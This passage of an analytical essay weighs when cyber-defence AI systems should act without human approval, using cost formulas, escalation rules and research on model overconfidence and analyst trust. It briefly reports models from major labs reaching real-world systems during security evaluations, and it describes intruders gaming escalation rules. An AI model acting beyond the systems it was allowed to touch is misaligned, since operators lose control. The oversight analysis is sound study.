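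Attackers also choose when to strike, and in the same summary, 83% of ransomware incidents happened outside business hours. *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer Sophos study of 661 cases from 70 countries. Approval delay therefore matters most at night, when fewer people are available.

Alert volume adds to the delay. An analyst who needs five minutes for each case can handle twelve an hour. If fifteen arrive each hour, the backlog grows by three an hour and reaches 24 by the end of an eight-hour shift. The next alert then waits two hours for a decision. Ko cites a count of 350,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, or about four a second. No single organisation has to make four decisions a second about them, but an attacker who can easily trigger alerts can lengthen the queue on purpose.

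### The break-even condition

A defender should wait for approval if waiting costs less on average than acting immediately. Suppose an alert arrives and the system proposes a containment action. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss per minute while a real attack continues, and d the approval delay in minutes. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, such as the business lost while a healthy server is offline, and r the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches. Assume for now that the reviewer approves every real case.

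If the system acts at once, it stops real attacks without delay but disrupts the business on every false alarm. The expected cost is

(1 − p)·C

If the system waits, a real attack causes a loss of L·d before the reviewer approves the action. The reviewer also lets through a share 1 − r of the false alarms, each of which costs C. The expected cost is

p·L·d + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·C

Acting at once is better when the first cost is lower than the second. The false alarms that the reviewer would have let through cost the same either way, so they cancel out, leaving

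p·L·d > (1 − p)·r·C

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected disruption that the reviewer prevents. They are equal when p = r·C / (r·C + L·d).

If L = $2,000, d = 15, C = $50,000 and r = 0.9, waiting through a real attack costs $30,000 and reviewing a false alarm saves $45,000 on average. The break-even value of p is therefore 45,000 / 75,000, or 0.6, so the system should act by itself if it estimates a more than 60% chance that the attack is real. These values are invented, and the table shows how far the threshold moves when they change.

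| Case | L per minute | d, minutes | C | r | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2,000 | 15 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Careless reviewer | $2,000 | 15 | $50,000 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Reviewer asleep at home | $2,000 | 60 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Faster review, equally careful | $2,000 | 5 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Faster review, careless | $2,000 | 5 | $50,000 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Isolating one laptop | $2,000 | 15 | $500 | 0.9 | 1.5% |
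| Slow intruder | $20 | 15 | $50,000 | 0.9 | 99% |

The case for human approval is weaker when the review is careless. If an alert is as likely to be real as false, acting at once has an expected cost of $25,000, compared with $17,500 for waiting for the careful reviewer and $32,500 for waiting for the careless one. A manager who insists on approval without checking its quality could therefore be paying for the delay and getting little protection.

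The Cipher Brief article calls this the worst of both options and cites a case that ProPublica reported in 2025. Because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access to sensitive systems, Microsoft had engineers in China prepare changes to government cloud systems and "digital escorts" in the United States enter them. The escorts knew less than the engineers and often did not understand what they were approving. Olson and Sarter's pilots were far better qualified and still missed many of the conflicts, so an organisation should measure r before relying on it.

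Assuming that reviewers approve every real case also favours review. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejects one real case in twenty, and an attack nobody stops costs $1 million, those rejections add $50,000 to the average cost of waiting for review during a real attack. The break-even p then falls from 60% to about 36%. A small rate of wrong rejections can therefore cost more than the fifteen-minute wait.

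The formula's other omissions make immediate action look better than it is. The formula assumes that the action stops the attack, but isolating one laptop achieves little if the intruder already has a second way in. It also treats each alert separately. If a faulty update makes the system flag the payroll software as an attack, the system may isolate every machine running that software within a minute, whereas a person asked to approve each isolation would probably become suspicious by the third request. An attacker who works out what triggers the system could also set off false alarms to make the firm shut down its own services.

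### Whether the system decides well enough

The break-even condition compares acting at once with waiting for a reviewer, but it leaves out the option of ignoring the alert. If r is zero, review only adds delay, so acting at once beats review for any p above zero. Acting may still be worse than ignoring the alert. Suppose only one alert in a hundred is real, as can easily happen because false alarms usually far outnumber attacks. With C at $50,000, automatic action costs an average of $49,500 per alert in disruption. Even if the action always worked, it would be better than ignoring the alerts only if an unchecked attack cost more than $4.95 million.

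The weakness of human review cannot establish the third premise, although people often argue as if it did. That premise needs evidence about the system, and there is little. The Cipher Brief article, which favours more autonomy, concedes that there is not yet enough evidence from realistic tests to justify trusting most autonomous capabilities in use or under consideration.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents suggest that a capable agent may act on machines its operators never meant it to touch. They don't show how often a defensive agent would isolate the wrong server, because the evaluations tested attacking ability.

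### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes the most prominent recent objection to the speed argument in the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (21 September 2026). Chismon begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. These questions have clear answers, and software can try one approach after another until it succeeds. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. If a system isolates the clerk's laptop and nothing more happens, it may have stopped an intruder or interrupted a backup.

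The other difference between attack and defence is how much a mistake harms the side that makes it. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. Martin gives Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down staff's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Because such mistakes do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

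In the break-even condition, C is close to zero for an attacker but can be enormous for a defender. Someone trying stolen passwords against a thousand firms loses almost nothing when 990 of them fail, so a human check on each attempt would save next to nothing. Attackers can drop human approval because they don't suffer the disruption, and that gives defenders no reason to follow them. This undermines a common form of the speed argument, that defenders must drop human approval because attackers have.

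But the objection does not support approval for every action. C differs greatly between actions, and in the table the threshold for isolating one laptop is 1.5%. A firm can let software isolate a laptop without approval and still require a manager's agreement before it takes payroll offline. Chismon's own post allows for such differences by giving defenders a framework for judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The first three largely determine how big C could be, and reversibility determines how long the firm bears it. Predictability matters because a firm that cannot foresee what an action will do cannot estimate C.

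If an attack and a botched defence would cause the same outage, and acting would certainly prevent the attack, then acting is better than doing nothing whenever the alert is more likely real than false. If a board punishes only the outages its own staff cause, staff will contain too few intrusions. Chismon's remark that the board "can't shout at an attacker over the phone" fairly describes how firms behave, but it is a poor reason to leave an intruder alone.

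Chismon's view is also about timing. Martin reports that Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved research problem and recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. Meanwhile, the NCSC and its parent agency, GCHQ, are building Cyber Shield, a national system in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, envisages agents that may not need human intervention to do this, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC evidently expects the third premise to become true for some actions, and it has told organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means until then.

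### Decisions that can wait

Many decisions in cyber defence are not urgent, such as when to put cleaned machines back on the network. With a long-term spy, there may even be reason to go slowly, because evicting the intruder from the one machine investigators know about may only warn the intruder to be careful on the others. Mandiant describes intruders who stayed for more than a year in network devices that ordinary security tools don't cover, using malware that survived reboots and standard clean-ups.

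Defenders often learn how urgent a case was only afterwards. Groups that specialise in initial access use low-impact techniques, such as fake browser updates, and the resulting alert looks like one for routine malware. The malware may be only a nuisance, or a ransomware group may already have its tools in place. Mandiant therefore advises treating such alerts as high priority and cleaning the first machine before an attacker starts working by hand. In the formula, L has to be an average over all the intruders who could have caused the alert, so a few very destructive ones can make it large.

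The speed argument is strongest when the intruder is on one ordinary computer, because isolating that computer causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while a delay could lead to heavy losses. Later in an intrusion, the remaining options, such as shutting down the login system, are far more disruptive, but the possible loss from waiting has also grown. The stage of the intrusion therefore doesn't determine by itself whether to wait for approval, and somebody has to weigh the disruption against the possible loss.

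### Making review faster

Organisations can also keep approval and shorten the delay. They can staff the centre at night, or let the analyst on duty approve actions that now need a manager. In the table, cutting the delay from fifteen minutes to five raises the break-even p from 60% to 82%, so review becomes worthwhile for many more alerts. Smaller firms can hire a managed detection and response service, an outside team that watches their network around the clock. SecurityBrief UK reports that organisations with such a service detected threats twice as quickly as those without. This is encouraging, but it measures detection rather than approval, and firms that pay for such a service may be better run in other ways.

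However, people need some minimum time to understand a case, and pressing them to decide faster may make them less careful. If the delay falls from fifteen minutes to five while r falls from 0.9 to 0.3, both sides of the condition shrink to a third and the break-even p is 60% again. Human approval is then no better compared with automatic action than it was before, even though the firm's average response time is much shorter. A firm that speeds up its reviews should therefore measure how many false alarms the reviewers still catch.

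Even a good reviewer is too slow for the fastest attacks, but the system can take a cheap step immediately and leave the expensive one to a person. Suppose that isolating the clerk's laptop without approval prevents 80% of the loss that would build up while a manager decides about the payroll server. Waiting fifteen minutes during a real attack then costs $6,000 instead of $30,000, and the break-even p for taking payroll offline without approval rises from 60% to 88%, which strengthens the case for keeping approval for the server.

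## Deciding which cases go to a person

An escalation rule determines which cases the system refers to a person. For example, a firm might let software isolate laptops immediately but leave decisions about the payroll server to a manager. Supervision by request depends on such a rule because the supervisor learns only of the cases the system refers. People can decide well before an attack whether an action is reversible, how much it affects and whether it needs special authority, but the system usually has to assess during the attack how confident it is and how unfamiliar the situation is.

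### What the action would do

The most common test is whether an action can be undone. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026), an account of that year's Las Vegas security conference, advises organisations to automate reversible, high-volume tasks and keep human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or do irreversible damage.

Isolating a clerk's laptop easily passes a test of reversibility, because an analyst can reconnect it in a minute. An analyst can reconnect a hospital server just as quickly, but that does not help a patient whose drug order nobody could read in the meantime. The test therefore has to ask whether the consequences of an action can be undone, as well as the command itself. The harm also depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. A ward can work from paper for ten minutes, but a server that the system wrongly isolates at two in the morning may stay offline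 until the day shift reports the problem.

A patch to a power plant's controller, a small computer that runs equipment such as valves, is harder to undo because removing it may mean stopping the equipment. *Black Hat USA Governing Security at Machine Speed*, from the advisory firm ISG, warns that AI-written fixes can be incomplete, add new defects or fail to account for what else depends on the software. ISG wants companies to test and approve such fixes like any other operational change, with a plan for reversing them. A plant usually has time for this because few patches have to be installed within seconds.

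The scope of an action is hard to judge from inside a security operations centre. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, divide the centre's work into 29 functions and rate the thinking, attention and coordination each needs. Carrying out a cyber action needs little of any of these, so it is a good candidate for automation. Estimating the action's effect on the organisation often requires people from outside the team, such as plant engineers or safety staff, who know things about the business that the security data do not show.

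The hospital therefore has to ask its clinicians in advance which servers matter, and record the answers where the system can read them. Such records go out of date, so the safest default is to treat any machine missing from them as critical. The hospital also needs to limit how many machines the system can isolate on its own, because isolating 300 laptops in ten minutes could close the hospital even if each isolation passes the test separately.

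Authority differs from the other tests because confidence cannot make up for a lack of it. Suppose the system finds the outside server that is receiving the clerk's data, and could log in and delete the stolen files. Even if the server certainly belongs to the attacker, the firm may have no legal right to touch it. The analyst on duty probably has no more right than the software, so the escalation rule has to specify who receives the case. This also matters when an administrator's account looks suspicious, because if an intruder controls the account, a request for approval sent to it would go to the intruder.

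### What the system knows

In the break-even condition, p is the system's confidence that an attack is real. The more an action affects and the harder it is to undo, the higher p must be before the system acts alone.

The formula can't account for unfamiliarity, because unfamiliarity makes p unreliable. A system trained on office networks might report 95% confidence about traffic from a hospital's infusion pumps, and nobody would have reason to believe that number. An unfamiliar case should therefore go to a person even when the system's confidence is high, unless the action would do almost no harm. This rule is difficult to apply because networks are full of unfamiliar but harmless events, such as the first night that new backup software runs.

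| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What it affects | Special authority | Role of confidence and familiarity | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop | Yes, within minutes | One employee | None | Modest confidence is enough, even in an unfamiliar case | The system |
| Isolating a hospital server | The connection, yes; missed care, no | Patients and wards | Clinical managers | High confidence in a familiar case may justify a milder first step | A person on call |
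| Disabling an administrator's account | Yes, if a second administrator is available | Everything that runs under the account | Sometimes | High confidence in a familiar case may be enough | The system or a person, depending on the firm |
| Patching a power-plant controller | Often only by stopping equipment | The plant and its customers | The plant's operators | Neither removes the need for testing | A person |
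| Acting on someone else's network | The firm may be unable to tell | The firm may be unable to tell | The owner or the state | Neither can replace permission | A person with legal authority, or nobody |

The administrator's account is the hardest of the five. Disabling it by mistake may stop overnight jobs across the firm, but an intruder who controls it can switch off the firm's defences, so waiting for approval is also very dangerous. The system could end the account's sessions and require a new login while it calls someone.

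The system's most common decision is to dismiss an alert. Because a dismissal changes nothing on the network and needs no special authority, it passes every test based on the action itself. It passes even if it leaves an intruder in place. A dismissal can go to a person only if the system is uncertain about its own judgement.

### When real attacks are rare

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 20 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events.

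Real alarms: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8

False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Of about 1,020 alarms a day, roughly 2% are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument with almost the same numbers, using the example of a small network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions that left ten entries each. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has a disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

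Reviewing 1,020 alarms a day at ten minutes each takes 170 hours, or 21 analysts working full shifts without a break. If the system refers only 1% of them, about ten, one analyst can review them in under two hours, but whether that is sensible depends on which ten the system picks.

| How the system picks the ten | Real attacks among them | Real attacks left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 19.6 |
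| Real attacks are about 50 times likelier than false alarms to be picked | 5 | 15 |
| Perfect ranking | 10 | 10 |

Even a perfect ranking leaves half of the 20 real attacks to the system, because only ten cases can go to a person. That may be acceptable if most of the attacks are minor. Suppose four would do serious damage. Ten places are enough for all four, but a system that picked cases at random would refer a serious one only about once every 25 days. A system that refers the alarms it is least sure about may not do much better, because it will never refer a serious attack that it confidently mistakes for routine malware.

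The system must then handle the other 1,010 alarms. If it isolates a laptop for every one, it cuts off about 990 healthy machines a day, at a cost of nearly half a million dollars using the earlier figure of $500 each. If it dismisses them all, the real attacks among them continue. Filtering, ranking and combining alerts before an analyst sees them is usually called *alert screening*. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

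Axelsson concluded that a detector's false-alarm rate limits its performance far more than the share of attacks it catches does. In the example, catching every attack instead of 99% would add one real alarm every five days. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 events would leave about 30 alarms a day, two thirds of them real, and one analyst could read them all in five hours. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach that rate and still catch even 50% to 70% of intrusive events.

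An intrusion usually leaves several traces and the detector needs to catch only one, which partly makes up for the traces it misses. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each of ten log entries, it would miss the whole intrusion only about once in a thousand times. In practice, a detector that does not recognise the intruder's technique may well miss all ten.

Many centres have no written escalation rule, so the alerts a person reads depend on how much time analysts have. A written rule would at least let the firm choose which alerts to leave unread. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them for lack of time. Axelsson had predicted that a security officer who mostly saw false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

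### Computing autonomy from trust

Mohsin and colleagues would set the division of labour with a formula. They rate a task's complexity and risk, and the analysts' trust in the system, from 0 to 1, and calculate

autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

human involvement = 1 − autonomy

The weights λ₁ and λ₂, each between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. The results fall into five levels, from manual work at level 0 to almost complete independence at level 4. At level 2, for example, a system isolates ordinary machines by itself but waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. At level 3, analysts review the system's work periodically but mostly step in when it reports uncertainty or a new pattern of attack.

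For the hospital server, complexity is 0.5, risk is 0.9 and both weights are 0.5, so the first bracket comes to 0.7. If trust is 0.2, autonomy is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is level 2. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.93, which is level 4, even though isolating the server is just as dangerous to patients as before. With complete trust, autonomy is 1 whatever the risk. The formula can also give values that are off the scale. If both weights, the complexity and the risk are 1 and trust is 0, autonomy is −1. Weights that add up to no more than 1 would prevent this. To stop trust from cancelling out risk, the formula would need to cap autonomy for risky actions, however high the trust.

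The framework also classifies tasks too broadly to replace a test of each action. It lists both automatic patching and blocking malicious addresses as routine work that needs no human involvement. Automatic patching is reasonable for the browser on a clerk's laptop but reckless for a power-plant controller.

The group tested the framework in war games on a simulated seaport with 55 virtual machines, where four attackers faced ten defenders. The attackers targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train. The defenders used CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. CyberAlly worked mainly at level 2. With its help, the share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, the time for a typical investigation from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first and gradually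 let CyberAlly do more, though they sometimes had to reverse its mistaken blocks. It isolated industrial controllers by itself in the train scenario, but needed approval to restart a service elsewhere in the exercise.

These large improvements are only weak evidence of how the assistant would choose cases on a working network. Three alarms in ten were real even before CyberAlly helped, compared with one in fifty in the example above. CyberAlly had also trained on data from five earlier exercises of the same kind, so the attacks were probably within its envelope of competence. The researchers report that misclassifications were rare but give no number, and a supervisor by request most needs to know how many attacks the assistant wrongly dismissed. They also did not compare the autonomy their formula recommends with other settings.

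The equation that sets human involvement at one minus autonomy is open to dispute, because people and software do not divide a fixed amount of control. Both can have a lot of control, as when a system chooses and carries out every action while an analyst watches each one and can stop it. When a playbook isolates a server at night, both can have very little, because the playbook makes no choices of its own and nobody may be watching. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected also showed that the share of the work done by people or software does not measure how much control they have.

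Yaich and colleagues also expect software agents to create work for people, and add supervising and configuring those agents to their list as a thirtieth function. Mohsin and colleagues themselves recommend kill switches and audit logs, which give people more control without reducing the system's autonomy. The equation is more plausible as a rough description of how much time analysts spend on a task.

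Because the formula counts the system's certainty as part of trust, an overconfident system gets more autonomy. If certainty makes up a third of trust, and the system reports an uncertainty of 0.2 when 0.8 would be accurate, then trust is 0.2 too high and human involvement is lower than it should be.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

The main weakness of supervision by request is that the system has to recognise when a case is beyond its competence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that this ability matters particularly for agents, which repeatedly choose whether to act, gather evidence, check a result or ask for help. Most of the recent evidence comes from programming and factual questions instead of live networks.

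Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked a second copy of each model to inspect the finished work and estimate the chance it was correct. The second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, when the true rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%.

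A firm can correct a uniformly overoptimistic model by scaling down its estimates, and this worked almost perfectly for GPT. But scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the same ten would go to the analyst. The researchers measured ordering by how often a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The models tended to do slightly better when they estimated their chances before starting, although the difference could be luck.

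Kaddour and colleagues warn that sending only low-confidence work to human reviewers is dangerous if the confidence estimates are poor. Across the three models they tested, 72% of the estimates for failed work were 70% or higher, so a rule that referred everything below 70% would have let nearly three quarters of the failures through. That share fell to 45% when the researchers told the models to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct.

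Falling confidence during a task was no better as a signal. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted successful tasks as readily as failing ones.

A defensive system that learns from its mistakes may refer more cases to its supervisor without getting much better at finding the ones that need a person. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a similar pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Most models could tell the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't somewhat better than chance,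 but all were overconfident. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more as they went along, mainly because they turned down more contracts. They got only slightly better at choosing which ones to turn down.

Training can improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating confidence that matches the eventual result. The trained agent could tell earlier which tasks it would fail, and it did not become worse at the tasks. Escalation rules need this kind of signal, but the clear results come from small models in two text-based simulations, and a trial on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive.

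Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) report a less encouraging result for unfamiliar cases in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten openly available models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how consistent their answers were, so a model was confident in a wrong answer if it would give that answer every time. If a defensive system behaves the same way, its confidence is least informative on unfamiliar cases, where the firm most needs it.

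Some evidence suggests that models overrate their own work in particular. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some of their own wrong answers up to 60% confidence, but gave the same answers close to zero when they came from a user. A firm might therefore have a different model decide which cases to refer to a person. Kaddour and colleagues found this less helpful in their programming tests. GPT favoured its own work, but Gemini also favoured GPT's, and every combination they tried was overconfident.

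Newer models are better at declining questions they can't answer, on at least one test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, because most tests reward guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the test. The lowest rate on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

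So models can largely stop guessing at facts. But a model can also get a low rate by refusing often, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score because it answered the most questions correctly, 79% of the total. Its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Recognizing that one has forgotten a fact is also easier than recognizing that an odd login is an attack, and nobody designed the questions to look like ones the model could answer.

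### Intruders who look ordinary

An intruder has a reason to make an attack resemble cases the system already handles. Axelsson describes anomaly detection as treating anything unusual for a user or a computer as suspect. Someone who logs in with a clerk's stolen password during office hours, and opens only files the clerk normally opens, does nothing that such a system would flag. A better disguise raises the system's confidence that the case is routine.

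An intruder who learns the escalation rule can also work around it. The intruder could split the attack into steps that each look legitimate, as the operators of the espionage campaign did, or fill the analyst's ten places by setting off a hundred strange but harmless alarms in a day. The supervisor would be busy with referred cases and might think the rule was working well.

Firms can take two precautions for actions, but neither helps with dismissals. The best protection is to rely on tests that do not require the system to understand its own limits. If every action on the hospital server must go to a person, an intruder cannot avoid that review by making the system overconfident. Firms can also use low confidence as a reason to send a case to a person, without letting high confidence exempt an action that the other tests would refer.

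For those, the firm can have an analyst review a random sample of the alarms that the system would have handled alone. Suppose two of the ten daily review places go to random checks, and 15 of the remaining 1,010 or so alarms are real attacks. The analyst will then find a real attack about every five weeks. This is far too slow to stop many intruders, but over a year it gives the firm an estimate of how many attacks its escalation rule fails to refer, provided that the analyst recognises them. Attacks that never set off an alarm would not appear in the sample.

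## When operators trust the system too little or too much

Even when an escalation rule sends the right case to the analyst on duty, the analyst can still accept a bad proposal or overrule a good one. If the system proposes taking the payroll server offline, for example, the decision depends partly on how much the analyst trusts the software.

Trust is an attitude, the analyst's expectation that the system will do its job when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that depends on how often it is right, in what conditions, and how much harm it can do when it is wrong. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving the system's proposal without opening the login records. An analyst with forty alerts waiting may rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to check its proposals. Another analyst may trust the system completely but still check every proposal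 because the firm's rules require it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what analysts will do or whether the system works.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on 18 interviews with senior practitioners in software engineering. They separate how an organisation comes to trust an AI system from what has to be trustworthy, which includes the agent's authority, the data it uses and the barriers around it. By that standard, a mediocre system behind strong barriers may deserve more trust than a good one with administrator access.

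Relying on automation too much is usually called misuse, and neglecting automation that would have helped is called disuse. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, gave the errors these names in 1997. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to language models that audit code, adds that false alarms often cause disuse. Misuse can lead people to follow incorrect advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

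The goal is calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system as far as it is reliable in the case at hand. John Lee and Katrina See set out the idea in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Suppose a system proposes 100 containment actions, 80 on laptops and 20 on servers, and is right about 76 of the laptops and 14 of the servers. It is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for laptops and 70% for servers. An analyst who knows only the overall figure will be too wary of the laptop proposals and too ready to accept the server ones. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows such differences. An analyst's resolution can be poor even when their trust is right on average.

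### Should people stay out of the loop?

The Pentagon was worried about disuse early on. *Man-on-the-Loop Architecture Research and Prototyping* (2018), a two-page fact sheet from Carnegie Mellon University's federally funded Software Engineering Institute, cites the Defense Science Board's warning that cyber-attacks would overwhelm in-the-loop defences. The prototype it describes, though, analysed intelligence and surveillance data. The Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted staff to trust the system enough that they "do not feel impelled to jump back into the loop".

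An analyst who stops every automatic isolation to check it brings back the approval delay, and the firm loses the speed it paid for. Security staff may be especially prone to this. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) summarises Lee and See's finding that people with high self-confidence and low trust in the automation return to manual control sooner.

But the office described its goal as a feeling among the staff, which could come from improving the system or from making the staff more comfortable with it as it is. The office probably meant the first, since the institute also prototyped a way to verify in real time that the system was operating correctly. Even so, the goal doesn't allow for times when the staff should jump back in. The crew of the China Airlines 747, for example, would have done better to take the controls sooner.

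In the earlier example, a system carries out 1,000 containment actions a month, 20 of which would seriously damage the business. A team that steps in 50 times and stops 15 of those 20 is supervising well. The Pentagon's measure would instead favor a team that steps in twice and stops none of them, because that team looks more confident. A better measure would count both the harmful actions that people stopped and the sound ones they interrupted.

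### What security staff say they want

Roch and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. Most were chief information security officers or held similar posts, and they averaged 15 years in the field. They described building trust in an AI tool much as they would with a new employee, starting it on minor tasks under close watch and giving it more freedom as it delivered results. One described the starting point as "never trust, and verify". Seven said they did not trust AI. Another expert was reluctant to use AI for security work because their organisation had tried a tool and got poor results.

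The experts wanted different levels of control for different tasks. They wanted to approve each action when the system isolated machines or installed patches in a major incident. Many would let the system act and then report when time was short or the action was easy to reverse. They had difficulty seeing how supervision by veto would apply to their tasks, even though that is what many people mean by on-the-loop control.

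These people decide whether to buy such systems, so their conditions matter. But most of them were managers, and the use of AI was still hypothetical for most of their daily tasks, so the interviews cannot show how an analyst handles a queue of alarms at night. A centre that receives a thousand alarms a day and has only a few analysts also cannot verify everything. Roch and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that experts need to trust AI enough to stop validating every action, which is close to the Pentagon's aim.

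Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found the opposite worry in later interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they spoke to 25 people in 17 organisations who worked in security operations centres and had used language models. The interviewees rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, above invented facts and leaked data. One manager said that people find a model works in daily life, so they use it at work, skip one review because skipping is easier, and then skip the next. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output.

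Those admissions are more convincing than the assurances, because interviewees may have exaggerated how carefully they check. The ranking is weaker evidence, because the researchers had put over-reliance on the list. The two studies also don't prove that the profession has moved from too little trust to too much, because they asked different questions of different people.

Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted language models to lean towards false alarms, since a person can discard a false alarm but a missed attack may be very expensive. Over a year, this preference could produce the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described, even if it seems prudent for a single alert. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. An analyst who has dismissed that alert two hundred times is less likely to notice when it is correct.

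### Autonomy that changes with the work

If no single amount of trust suits every task, the system's autonomy could change during an incident. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues asked 103 participants to judge ten written scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response, then interviewed 22 of the participants. The results suggested setting the agent's autonomy for each phase of the work according to how predictable the tasks are and how fully formal procedures cover them. An agent might isolate laptops on its own while the team follows a standard procedure, then go back to proposing actions when the investigators find something new.

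Participants also thought it vital that the agent adapt as a human colleague would. A written scenario can reveal such preferences, but it states which mode the agent is in. On a real shift, an analyst might not notice that the agent had stopped asking for approval. Olson and Sarter's pilots did worst when the automation did more than they expected, so every change of mode is another chance to make the same mistake.

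Britain has tried such arrangements with military users. The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the defence ministry's science laboratory funded until March 2025, studied software that could defend military platforms by itself. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that led this research, reports at least ten interviews with military stakeholders and plans for several prototypes. According to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the researchers then evaluated prototypes with military users to see how different autonomy modes "can help build trust and encourage adoption". The announcement gives no sample size or results, so it shows little more than that the trials took place. The stated aim was also only to increase trust and adoption, whereas a test of whether users trusted the system the right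 amount would have to count the times they were right to refuse it.

### Analysts who see a wrong verdict

The clearest evidence about reliance comes from an experiment with planted mistakes, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product, an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A third group received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know an agent was involved.

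The agent had made no mistakes on the original set of 93 emails, so the researchers created some by reversing its verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. The researchers told the first group that the agent was right in about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones, which matched its accuracy in the queue.

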